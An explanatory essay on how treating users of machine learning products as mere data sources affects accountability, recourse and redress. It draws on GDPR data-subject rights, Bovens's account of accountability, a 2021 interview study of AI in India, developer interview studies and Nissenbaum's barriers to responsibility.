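# Treating users as data subjects: effects on accountability in machine learning products

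## What it means to treat users as data subjects

Machine learning products are software that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the examples come from the people who use the products. A translation app stores the sentences people type, a lender stores repayment records, and a chatbot company stores ratings. Companies use these records, called behavioural traces, to run the product and build its next version. Critics say many companies have come to see users as little more than a supply of data. They call this treating users as "data subjects", though the phrase means something close to the opposite in law. They argue that this treatment of users is why a person harmed by a product may find nobody to review the error or compensate them.

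A tenant who is new to the country might use a free translation app to read a letter from her landlord. The letter asks her to say by 3 March whether she wants to stay, but the app translates this as "after 3 March". She taps "copy" and sends the translation to her flatmate. On 5 March she writes to the landlord, who has already promised the flat to someone else, and she and her flatmate spend €900 on moving out. The company's log of the session contains the letter, the translation, one tap on "copy", a duration of forty seconds and no second attempt. Every figure the company could compute from that log makes the session look like a success. Better analysis of the log would not reveal the €900 loss, because it happened weeks later and outside the app.

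### The legal sense and the critics' sense

The legal sense comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 4(1), reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *GDPR* glossary, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and that person is the data subject. A "natural person" is a human being, not a company. Identification can be indirect, so the tenant is a data subject even if the log holds an account number instead of her name, as long as someone can trace the number to her. The landlord, whose name and address are in the letter, is also a data subject, even though he has never opened the app.

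With the status come rights against the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data (here, the app company). Most of them stand in the GDPR's third chapter, *Rights of the data subject*:

- Access (Article 15): the tenant can ask whether the company holds data about her and get a copy, along with the purposes and the recipients.
- Correction (Article 16): she can require the company to correct inaccurate data about her.
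- Erasure (Article 17): she can require deletion on certain grounds, for instance when she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis. The company may keep what it needs for legal claims, among other exceptions.
- Objection (Article 21): she can object to processing that the company justifies by its own legitimate interests. It must then stop, unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override hers or needs the data for legal claims.
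- Human review of some automated decisions (Article 22): she has a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let her reach a human, put her side and contest the decision.
- Compensation (Article 82): as GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* sets it out, anyone who suffers damage, financial or otherwise, from an infringement of the Regulation can claim for it.

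The company has a month to respond to a request under the third chapter, or three if the matter is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. *Respect individuals’ rights*, a guide from the European Data Protection Board, cautions that some of the rights do not apply in every situation.

These rights would help the tenant less than the list suggests. Access would get her the log, which proves what the app displayed. Correction fits badly because the log is an accurate record of an inaccurate translation. Erasure would destroy her own evidence, whereas Article 18 would let her have the company keep data that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. Article 22 hardly applies, because translating a letter is not a decision about her, though an automatic ban on her account might be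 one if the effects were grave enough. On compensation, *data breach compensation*, from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, points out that an infringement alone is not enough and that the claimant must have suffered damage. The tenant has suffered damage, but there is no obvious infringement, since a company can handle her data impeccably and still mistranslate her letter. To recover the €900, she would have to try contract or consumer law, if they apply to a free app at all.

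The European Commission has also proposed changing some of these rules. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments unveiled in November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data might fall outside it even where someone could use them to identify a person. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They supported simpler handling of requests that are "unfounded or excessive", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 from a right to be free of automated decisions into a provision on when organisations may make them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. As of late October 2026, none of this was law, and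 negotiations could not start until the European Parliament settled its own position.

Critics use "data subject" to mean a person who supplies data but is treated as having no rights and no say in what follows. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of AI in India, is the best-known statement of this criticism. It reports the view that AI makers saw Indians as "agency-less data subjects" whose traces improve models. The tenant can be a data subject in both senses at once. She has a data subject's enforceable rights in law as soon as the company stores her letter under her account, and she also fits the critics' sense if nobody at the company ever deals with her except as a row in the log.

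Gordon Hull of UNC Charlotte thinks companies profit from treating users as people when enforcing contracts but not when users claim to have been wronged. The main example in Hull's *The Death of the Data Subject* is a lawsuit against Facebook under an Illinois statute that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data such as face measurements. Facebook argued that the statute protected no substantive interest of the users who sued, and that its photo-tagging software did not really recognise faces. On that account, there was no person in the data whom the company could have wronged. Yet when a user clicks "agree" on terms of service with an arbitration clause, companies treat that user as a competent adult bound by a contract. Facebook's argument eventually failed, but Hull thinks later Supreme Court decisions have made it more likely to succeed in federal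 courts.

Hull also describes the transactional framing that makes the arrangement look fair, in which people choose to disclose information in return for something of value. On this view, the tenant got a free translation, the company got her sentences, and neither owes the other anything more. Hull replies that people give off a great deal of data without choosing to, and that companies infer more about them from what others disclose. The landlord in the example illustrates the problem, since his name and address went into the log and he got nothing for them.

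### Who stands where

The word "user" does not cover everyone a product can hurt. The tenant is a user because she operates the app, but she is not a customer, because she does not pay. Suppose the customers are letting agencies, which buy a business version with a contract and a named contact for problems, and which can switch to another supplier. The landlord is a data subject in the legal sense but neither a user nor a customer. The flatmate never opened the app and is not named in the letter, but still lost a home because of the translation. If the company holds no data about the flatmate, data protection law gives the flatmate nothing to request.

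All four people are affected, but a remedy that helps one can be useless to another. A telephone line for paying customers does not help the tenant. A "report this translation" button in the app might help her, but not the flatmate.

### Accountability, recourse and redress

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as something an outsider can check for. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequences itself, but they must be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only volunteering information.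 A separate paper, Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, which is what people often mean when they praise an organisation for behaving openly and decently. The mechanism is the one that matters for the tenant, because a company can be full of well-meaning people and still answer to nobody.

Bovens had European public bodies in mind. A private company does not answer to a parliament, so anyone applying his account to a product has to identify the forum. If the tenant writes to the app's support address and gets an automatic thank-you, the company does not have to answer her question and faces no consequences if it doesn't. Publishing error rates every quarter is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, since no particular forum has to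 examine the figures. Inviting fifty recent immigrants to a workshop before the next release is participation, which feeds into future decisions, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. If the tenant takes the company to a small claims court, every element of accountability is present, because the company has to explain the translation to a judge who can question it, rule against it and order it to pay.

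Even a forum that can impose consequences may struggle to find the right party to question. Sambasivan and colleagues cite four barriers to responsibility in computer systems that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. The translation app could easily run into all four. One firm trained the model and another built the app around it. The engineers file the mistranslation as a bug and treat bugs as a normal part of software. Support staff tell the tenant that the system produced it. The terms of service reserve all rights in the software to the company but disclaim liability for any loss it causes.

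Recourse and redress are easy to confuse. Recourse is a way for a person to get a decision reviewed or changed. (Machine learning researchers use "algorithmic recourse" more narrowly, for computing the easiest change a person could make to get a better decision from a model.) Redress makes good a harm already suffered, through correction, compensation, an apology or a change of practice. If the tenant reports the translation and a linguist fixes it, she has had recourse but has still lost €900. If the company sends her €900 just to end the complaint, without checking the translation, she has had redress of a sort, but the next tenant will get the same wrong date. Bovens observes that ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective in obtaining redress even though they cannot impose sanctions.

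### The claim and its rivals

The critics' charge is a claim about causes, and it has four steps:

1. The teams that build a product know the people who use it through their traces.
2. They measure the product's success on those same traces.
3. Complaints feed none of the measures, so no employee has the job of dealing with them and no budget pays for it.
4. People whom the product harms therefore get no redress.

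The translation app fits this account because the example was built to fit it. In a real company, the third step is the one that most needs evidence. Complaints are also records, so a company can count them per thousand sessions and give a manager a target for them. A team could therefore know its users only through data and still notice when it hurts them. The fourth step can fail too, because a court or regulator sometimes provides redress, whatever the company thinks of its users.

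Cost is the simplest of the other explanations for the same silence. If the app handles ten million translations a day and one in ten thousand leads to a complaint, it receives a thousand complaints a day. At ten minutes each, these would keep about 21 people busy full time. A company that earns nothing from its free version may decline to hire them, even if its staff sympathize with the tenant. If cost is the reason, paying customers should get help that free users do not, but the transactional framing predicts much the same, so this comparison does little to distinguish the two explanations.

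Scale is a separate difficulty because money does not always solve it. The tenant's complaint needs a reviewer who reads both languages and can tell what a landlord meant, and the app may cover a hundred languages. The company may also ignore her because weak laws let it, in which case it should behave better in countries where regulators act. Some of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed blamed weak policy and enforcement, along with the attitudes of AI makers. Another possible reason is that the tenant depends on the app. If she cannot read her post without it, she will keep using it whether or not anyone answers her, so the company does not risk losing her by ignoring the complaint. If dependence is the reason, companies should listen more where users can leave.

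To show that a team's view of its users has its own effect on accountability, we would need to find neglect that persists even where review is cheap, there are few users, the law requires a response and people can go elsewhere. Or we would need to find a team that began to see its users differently and built a proper complaints process while everything else stayed the same. Such clean comparisons are rare. Causation may also run the other way. A company that can't afford to talk to ten million people may come to think of them as rows in a log because the log is all it has.

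## The 2021 interview study in India that described the problem

Sambasivan and four colleagues, all at Google Research, studied whether the usual methods for making machine learning fair would work in India, since researchers had built most of them around American law and American categories such as race. They report three themes: unreliable data, double standards among the makers of AI, and an enthusiasm for AI that few people in India questioned. The charge about data subjects belongs to the second theme. The researchers did not set out to study complaints, and most of what the paper reports about recourse fits in one long paragraph.

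### Thirty-six interviews

The main evidence is hour-long video interviews, conducted in English, with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers. Eleven came from computer science, nine from activism, six from law and public policy, and five from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. The rest were two development economists, two sociologists and a journalist. All had spent between 10 and 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Twenty-four lived in India, nine in the United States, two in Europe and one in Southeast Asia. The research team chose people for relevant experience, approached them directly or through personal contacts, and stopped when further interviews added nothing new.

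Two members of the team then built a code book, a list of labels for sorting passages of the transcripts. It had seven main headings, including "law and policy" and "ML makers". The themes came from the sorted passages rather than from a hypothesis fixed beforehand. The team did choose its viewpoint in advance, and describes it as feminist, decolonial and anti-caste. (Caste is a ranked social identity that Indians receive at birth and mostly marry within.) Alongside the interviews, the team read news reports, policy documents, community media and earlier research on Indian systems, starting with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, in 2009. Some of the paper's best-known examples come from this reading rather than the interviews.

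### The "bottom billion"

Several respondents said that AI developers, whether Indian or foreign, state or private, treated Indian communities as "petri dishes" for their models. Many objected that developers saw Indians as "bottom billion data subjects" ("bottom billion" refers to the world's poorest people). They complained about intrusive models, automation without consent, too little research with users, and cheap or free products of a low standard. Several described the developers' mindset as transactional, much like the exchange of data for services that Hull criticises.

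Unreliable data, one of the study's themes, makes this worse because the traces often misrepresent the people who leave them. Indian women often borrow phones, so one account may record two people's behaviour. One respondent's research on lending found women who expected a credit model to be biased against them, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and repaid them. The lender's records would credit the men. Auto-rickshaw drivers cancelled rides in the app but carried the passengers anyway for cash, so the log showed completed rides as cancelled. Unlike the log in the translation example, which was accurate but left out the harm, these records can be wrong about who did what. A woman who wanted to correct one would first have to prove that it was about her.

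### Two passengers and a regulator

Respondents saw recourse for Indians as either non-existent or culturally insensitive and dehumanising. The paper's two main examples come from ride-hailing. One respondent sought redress from a ride-hailing company after an assault in a taxi, and the company's staff violently questioned the respondent about their clothing. A computer scientist gave the other example second-hand, about a blind passenger who had chosen to pay electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left when the passenger explained why that was a problem. "No way to report it," the computer scientist said. The paper does not name the company or give a date. A reporting button might have helped the blind passenger, but it would not have helped the respondent whose complaint did reach the company's staff.

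Respondents also said that companies sometimes did not recognise an incident until an activist contacted staff directly. This is slightly at odds with "non-existent", since staff could evidently act if the complaint came from someone with a direct contact at the company.

Official records support much of this picture. In May 2022, India's Central Consumer Protection Authority sent notices to the ride-hailing platforms Ola and Uber. According to Rediff's *Consumer protection agency sends notice to Ola, Uber* (2022), the faults the authority listed included poor responses from customer support and drivers who refused online payment and demanded cash, which is close to the blind passenger's story. Onmanorama (2022) reported that the authority also objected to the platforms' inadequate procedures for handling grievances. A national helpline had registered 2,482 grievances against Ola in thirteen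 months. The Free Press Journal's *Ola, Uber slapped with notices from consumer protection watchdog* put the total against both platforms since 2017 at almost 19,000.

Yet the same records are evidence against the claim that Indians had no recourse. Thousands of people complained to a government helpline, and their complaints eventually had consequences. By October 2024, after the authority had intervened, Ola's website gave the name, phone number and email address of a grievance officer, ETV Bharat reported. The authority also told Ola to let passengers choose between a refund to their bank account and a coupon, according to News On AIR's *CCPA Directs Ola to Develop Mechanism Providing Choice to Consumers* (2024). None of this required Ola to change its view of its passengers first, which fits the weak-law explanation better than the one based on attitudes. Some respondents had also blamed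 weak enforcement.

It is harder to tell whether passengers are now better off. The helpline registered 2,061 complaints against Ola between January and early October 2024, or about 220 a month, compared with about 190 a month in the earlier period, when the pandemic was still keeping people at home. Without the number of rides, neither figure shows how often things go wrong. The most frequent complaints in 2024 were about fares, refunds and wrong drop-off points, so they show little about how Ola treats a disabled passenger or one who reports an assault.

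### The sanitation workers

In one of the paper's examples, the people tracked by a product never chose to use it. Sambasivan and colleagues took the example from a HuffPost India investigation into Panchkula, a city in northern India that had contracted to rent 958 wrist trackers for its sanitation workers. Each tracker had a GPS unit, a camera, a microphone and a SIM card. If a worker left her assigned area, or if the tracker switched off during her shift, her supervisor got an alert and could dock her pay. Many of the workers were Dalits, who are ranked lowest in the caste hierarchy, and worked on contracts without the security of permanent staff. Some women stopped going to the toilet at work because they feared the camera. "We have no opportunity to voice our complaints," said one worker, who feared losing the job. The supplier's representative replied that the system had improved efficiency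 and had caught people sending substitutes to do their work. The municipal commissioner did not know how the system stored the data or who else received it.

Sambasivan and colleagues report one detail differently from the HuffPost India article they drew on. They write that workers waited for the tracker to die before going home. In the article, a worker says that workers are marked absent if the tracker dies, and describes leaving it locked in a two-wheeler until the family is asleep, then charging it indoors.

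The case only partly fits the criticism that users are treated as data subjects. Panchkula tracked its workers to control them, not to improve a model, and an alert that goes off when someone crosses a line on a map does not need machine learning. The city was the customer, and the workers could not take the tracker off without risking their wages. Their dependence on their employer explains their silence better than what engineers may have thought of them.

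Recourse was slow to arrive in nearby Chandigarh. About 4,000 sanitation workers there had to wear similar watches, according to Undark's *In India, Digital Snooping on Sanitation Workers*. The watches reported wrong locations, which led to heavy deductions from workers' pay, HuffPost India found in a later report. More than a year after the watches were introduced, the city's commissioner announced that salaries would depend on their live location. At the same meeting, he promised a committee to hear complaints about faulty locations, Sandeep Rana reported in the *Tribune*.

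In 2022 privacy campaigners and a lawyers' association took the matter to the National Commission for Safai Karamcharis, a public body concerned with sanitation workers. The commission directed four cities to submit reports, according to Anushka Jain's *The National Commission for Safai Karamcharis takes action to protect sanitation workers*. Save Our Privacy titled its follow-up *6 months on, still no update from municipal corporations*. In Bovens's terms, the commission was a forum that could ask questions, but the cities apparently felt free not to answer. By October 2025 Chandigarh was moving its staff to face recognition for attendance, again linking salaries to the record, according to HRKatha's *Chandigarh Municipal Corporation to implement facial authentication from 1 November* (2025).

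### The clerk who could fix it

Many respondents had a more mundane explanation for missing recourse. They said AI systems had removed the street-level bureaucrats (officials who deal with the public face to face), administrative offices and front-line workers that used to provide it.

A respondent from science and technology studies described communities that could not tell why their welfare had stopped: "they don't know who to go to to fix the problem". Suppose a widow's pension stops because her name is misspelt in the register. Under the old arrangement, a clerk at the local office who knows her finds the error and corrects it. If a central server instead stops the payment automatically after comparing the register with an identity database, the clerk may still be at the desk, but can see no more than the widow can and has no authority to restart the money. Respondents added that people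 with little schooling or legal knowledge find the technology hard to understand, so they struggle to challenge it even when they find the right office.

This is probably the paper's most useful point about accountability, and it holds regardless of how anyone views the widow. A welfare department could care about her a great deal and still take away the clerk's authority because a central system looked cheaper or more consistent. The point also holds without machine learning, since an ordinary database with a strict matching rule would do the same damage.

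The old intermediaries did not always act in her interest, though. A clerk who can restart a pension can also ask for a bribe to do it. Sambasivan and colleagues mention data workers who made up entries without talking to the people the entries were about. They also report that many respondents valued social audits, in which villagers check the official records of public programmes, partly to stop officials from siphoning off funds. A social audit comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than a helpful clerk does, because officials have to explain the records to the people described in them.

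Some newer systems keep the intermediary and give her the software. In *Designing with Culture*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain studied chatbots that support community health workers in rural India, and had 61 of these workers compare versions that framed the same health content differently. A patient can still find the health worker and ask her about the advice. But the study was about trust and preference, and the health worker may still have no way to get the chatbot corrected.

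### Five distances

Sambasivan and colleagues describe the gap between models and oppressed communities as technical, social, ethical, temporal and physical distance, but they don't define these terms. Physical distance might be the remote server in the pension example, and technical distance the difficulty of understanding what it did. The meaning of temporal distance is much less clear.

The study presents the most evidence on social distance. Nearly all respondents said that AI makers, including Indian ones, were far removed from the communities they served, and several described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged classes and castes. "They've never encountered discrimination in their life," said one computer scientist. A legal researcher argued that Brahmins (members of the highest-ranked caste group) working in Silicon Valley do not question the social order they grew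 up in, and that their white colleagues do not understand caste well enough to spot the harm. If so, a team could look diverse to an American employer and still include nobody likely to notice a caste problem. The industry usually answers that it hires on merit, but many respondents said that merit in India is partly a product of caste privilege.

The paper has no figures for the caste of people on AI teams. It instead cites the caste backgrounds of many graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology, founders of early software companies and Nobel laureates. A footnote says India's technology workforce does slightly better on gender than America's, although nearly 80% of women leave computing by their thirties.

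Social distance could easily explain why a team fails to foresee harm. Respondents worried about safety apps whose mostly middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could bring heavier policing to people who had never opened the app. A team with no members from those areas might not foresee this. But a team can add a complaint button without sharing a blind passenger's background, so social distance explains the lack of recourse less well than it explains bad design.

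### What the authors proposed

The authors thought that adjusting models to treat Indian groups more equally could amount to "window dressing". They wanted communities to help identify problems, decide what fairness requires and design systems, and they wanted researchers to make lasting commitments to those communities. They suggested gathering data through community workers whom people already trust, and explaining how others might use the data later. They also recommended human intermediaries and partnerships with charities to restore some of the help that automation had removed. The paper has no evidence on whether companies would act on what communities told them.

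Outside the companies, they called for an "ecosystem" of civil society, media, industry, courts and government that could hold AI makers to account. Their model was the American campaign against facial recognition, in which researchers, journalists and politicians together won bans and moratoria. The journalist they interviewed said India lacked the press for this because its technology reporters covered the business side: "We don't ask tough questions of the state or tech companies." The letter about the sanitation workers' trackers is a small example of such an ecosystem, and it also shows how limited one is when nobody can compel a reply.

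The proposals on recourse lack detail. The study recommends that fairness researchers engage with user feedback and consider "whether the recourse is meaningful", but it does not discuss who should hear a complaint, how quickly, or who should pay when the complaint is justified.

### How far the evidence goes

The study did not measure recourse. The paper has no data on how many people complained, how long they waited or what they got. It also attributes views to "several" or "many" respondents, so a reader cannot tell whether four people or fourteen described a transactional mindset.

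The evidence for the comparison with the West is even weaker. Sambasivan and colleagues write that Western companies were "moderately responsive" to reports of bias, and cite in their introduction Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, along with research on bias in commercial face analysis. These cases involve firms under pressure from prominent research and public campaigns, and do not show that an individual user in Ohio gets a better answer from customer support than one in Nagpur. A fair test would be to send the same complaint to the same company from both places. The evidence supports the published abstract, in which makers "appear to follow double standards", better than the blunter abstract on Google's own website, in which users get "third world treatment".

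Yoav Goldberg (2021), in an otherwise admiring critique, doubted that the problems were particularly Indian. He thought almost any country, including European ones, could replace India in the paper, and noted that nine of the 36 respondents were in the United States. If Goldberg is right, the double standard looks doubtful, but the charge about data subjects becomes broader, since users elsewhere would be meeting much the same silence. The study acknowledges that its concerns may apply to other countries.

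Goldberg also complained that the paper had nothing to do with Google's own products, and would have preferred an ethics team that audited those products privately, as a security team does. The researchers' employment at Google gives reasons both to trust the evidence and to question it. They had little to gain from exaggerating their own industry's faults, but the respondents knew who was interviewing them. People inside a company like Google are also among the few who might be able to compare its handling of complaints across countries, and the paper contains no such comparison.

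Later research has mostly pursued other parts of the agenda. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) audits image generators for caste bias, and *Sima AIunty* (2026) is a similar audit of matchmaking by language models. Both examine what models produce, and neither tests whether a person harmed by the output can get it corrected. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) supports the 2021 paper's premise that fairness research concentrates on the West. The closest follow-up on accountability, *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), studies users of instant loan apps, but Sambasivan co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

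The biggest gap is in the evidence for a "mindset". The authors recruited respondents for their work with marginalised communities, and did not set out to interview the product teams whom the respondents criticised. The respondents inferred an attitude from poor products and poor support. They may well be right, but a small budget would also produce a low-quality app with no complaints desk. Thirty-six experienced observers can establish that certain failures happen, and can point to causes that outsiders would miss, like the clerk's lost authority. Researchers would have to interview AI makers to learn how they think about the people in their data.

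## How AI developers describe the people behind their data

The AI engineers in one interview study generally accepted that their systems could hurt people, but thought preventing the harm was someone else's job. Developers in another study were much harsher, though about the field workers who gathered their data rather than about users. Making redress part of engineers' jobs might work if they had only seen complaints as another team's responsibility, but probably wouldn't if they thought the people complaining were lazy or dishonest.

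### Responsibility up and down the supply chain

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers and seven contributors to open source projects. All but one of the 27 were men. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals from participants, so the interviews show how some engineers reason but can't be used to estimate how common that reasoning is.

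An AI product often contains parts from several organisations. In one of the paper's examples, open source developers turned academic research into a pre-trained model, and a contractor adapted it to a power plant's equipment to detect intruders. Engineers near the start of such a chain tended to see harm as remote. One compared the work to making equipment for a pipe factory, whose pipe someone else turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

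Another participant built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it was an open source project. He said that people cared more about performance numbers than about the meaning of the translation, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. If the translation app used by the tenant who lost €900 included his component, the app's makers could answer that they had relied on other people's published work. Their answer and his would both be accurate, but neither would compensate her.

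Widder and Nafus took remarks like these as sincere descriptions of the job rather than attempts to avoid blame. An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), had found much the same pattern. Its respondents wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the responsibility with their users.

One engineer's story suggests that a team can care about people it knows only through data. A client asked her team to track the movements of garment workers and called the project "object tracking". She never met the workers, but she watched the raw training videos instead of relying on a summary, and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would count a worker's break as doing nothing. Her team quietly gave the project low priority until the client went away. Her sympathy gave the workers no say, however, and the client could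 still hire another firm.

### Field workers as data collectors

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with developers building AI for low-resource settings. The developers depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists to create their datasets, but treated them as data collectors and wanted standardised tasks that anyone could repeat. A farmer who could explain why a crop failed, for example, might spend the day taking identical photographs of leaves. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts' work habits and described the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. Some tried to improve the data by disciplining them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call the result deskilling.

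This is closer to the mindset that respondents described in the 2021 study of AI in India, although Sambasivan also led that study. It also concerns field workers, who supply data as a task, whereas users leave traces while doing something else, and the data may describe a third person who did neither. Developers who hold field workers in contempt may not feel the same about users. Their contempt could still easily suppress complaints, because a developer who thinks a farmer is lazy may hear "this form is wrong" as an excuse.

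Two papers also give reason to doubt that laziness was the main problem. Sambasivan and other researchers had earlier interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about "data cascades", in which flaws in data compound and cause trouble later. They put the prevalence at 92% and attributed cascades to conventional practices that undervalue data quality. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers use experts, also points to limited direct contact between developers and field workers.

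Companies' instructions to outsourced labellers set out a similar relationship. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight machine learning practitioners who commissioned such work. They studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. Clients decided in advance how workers should interpret and sort the data, mostly with profit in mind. Poverty and dependence on the work left the workers little choice but to obey, and the software and performance metrics restricted them further.

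Suppose a labeller has to mark translated letters to tenants as "fluent" or "not fluent". She notices a wrong deadline in a fluent translation before the tenant does, but the form has no place to report it. She marks the translation as fluent, and the next model is trained on the error as a good example.

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an Indian group that builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or responded to it. To write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models, Tattle brought together 23 contributors, including social workers and journalists, for six 90-minute workshops. The contributors collectively chose one of the two hazards and wrote prompts through discussion. Tattle struggled to decide what fair pay would be and what rights contributors should have over the dataset. Its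 method would also be hard to extend to millions of labels.

A team that respects the people behind its data may still reduce them to data if it collects their input in too narrow a format. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnography of a team that valued its education experts. The experts nonetheless found that short written answers left out much of their reasoning about teaching.

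### Components, datasets, dashboards and support desks

Outsourced labelling and modular software are two of several ordinary arrangements that separate developers from the people their products affect. Programmers divide a large system into modules so that a colleague can use one without knowing how it works inside. Widder argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023) that this splits up the knowledge needed to judge the whole system. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes how the supplier often also keeps control of the module and rents it out as a service. The firm behind the translation app may then be unable to repair its own translations.

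Developers who use a ready-made dataset may not know how the data was collected. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study, a student, was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. The amount of light in the machine could affect the images, but he did not know how the hospital had gathered them. "I don't know what the X-ray machine looks like," he said. Better documentation might not have helped, because he lacked the background to interpret it.

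As a product grows, its developers stop knowing users personally and rely on numbers instead. One participant knew all his clients and what they did with the product, but expected to lose track after its public release, when there might be 10,000 of them. Others said that meeting customers in person, or following up after a prototype, "doesn't scale". A dashboard is the obvious substitute for this contact, though Widder and Nafus did not study dashboards. A later paper, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), argues that ethics work marginalises lived experience when it favours things people can quantify. The tenant's story would count as lived experience, and a chart of session lengths would not include it.

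Companies also deliberately separate engineers from customers. A technical lead at a virtual reality firm with defence clients was glad that program managers acted as a "buffer". He was sometimes drawn into conversations with customers, and the firm was changing its process to stop this because, he said, "frankly, I shouldn't be" involved. At another company, a researcher who regularly talked to customers said that engineers usually filled in the ethics assessment. He thought someone who knew the customers might do it better, but filling it in was not his role.

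### Where the tenant's complaint stops

The tenant might write to the app's support address about the wrong deadline because she wants the company to fix the error and pay back the €900.

The support agent believes her. The agent can refund purchases, but she has never bought anything, and the terms of service exclude liability for losses. The agent has no authority to make an exception for her €900 claim, so they apologise, file a ticket under "translation quality" and close the case, and no engineer will ever see the claim.

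A conscientious product manager sends an error report about a mistranslated deadline to an engineer, who reproduces the mistake but cannot fix it because the model belongs to a supplier. The supplier tests each new version on 10,000 sentences, of which four contain a similar deadline. Fixing all four would raise the score by 0.04 percentage points, which is less than the score varies between versions. The supplier asks for more examples, but the engineer has none because people who miss a deadline weeks later rarely trace it to a translation. The ticket eventually expires.

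*The Org Chart Problem* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes real teams passing on failures in much the same way. The machine learning team thinks monitoring belongs to the platform team. The platform team provides infrastructure but not business logic, and the product engineers own the interface but not the model. According to the post, "Nobody is lying about their responsibilities." *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and adds that poor record-keeping makes it hard to find whoever could remedy the harm.

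The tenant's complaint can fail even if nobody who handles it regards her as a mere source of data. One manager with a compensation budget could have settled it on the first day without changing anyone's opinion of users. Critics could reply that senior managers chose not to create that post, and that their view of users may have influenced the choice. Interviews with engineers cannot resolve this, because they can show how people work within an organisation but not why its leaders designed it that way.

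### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum identified her four barriers to accountability in 1996, using among other examples the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People usually blame someone who both caused a harm and was at fault. Computing makes each condition harder to establish:

- Many hands: several people contribute to the harm, and perhaps none of them caused it alone or acted carelessly. Hundreds of practitioners may contribute modules to one AI product, according to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*.
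- Bugs: machine learning strengthens the excuse that errors are normal, because developers expect a model to be wrong some of the time. *What's my role?* (2024) cites a similar warning about "inevitable" machine learning bugs. A target of 98% accuracy does not tell anyone which of the remaining errors the team could have prevented.
- Blaming the computer: an essay on AIhub argues that calling autonomous systems moral agents also deflects responsibility.
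- Ownership without liability: the European Union had planned a directive on liability for AI, but has withdrawn it, the AIhub essay notes.

*No One to Blame*, a 2026 analysis of why AI accountability fails, suggests that little has changed. It sorts the causes into nine categories, including overlapping roles within an organisation, supply chains between organisations and the treatment of AI as if it were an actor.

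These barriers can block a complaint regardless of what the engineers think of users. Nissenbaum wanted clearer standards of care, so that people could tell negligence from bad luck, and thought strict liability worth considering. Under strict liability, the producer of a defective product pays for the harm even if nobody was careless, so the tenant would no longer have to find out who was at fault. She might still never learn why the app got the date wrong, and Nissenbaum warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability.

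### Moral distance and the power to act

Nissenbaum's barriers make the responsible person hard to find, while the theory of moral distance concerns whether that person would feel responsible. In *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Carolina Villegas-Galaviz and Kirsten Martin start from the idea that people behave less ethically towards those they do not see. They argue that AI adds two kinds of distance. Proximity distance is separation in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, complex procedures and reliance on general principles.

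Time can distance engineers from the people their product affects. By the time the tenant lost the flat, the engineers were probably working on another version. General principles can also create distance, because a team can adopt "fairness" as a value and score well on it without hearing from any tenants. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend an ethics of care, which pays attention to particular people, their circumstances and their dependence on others.

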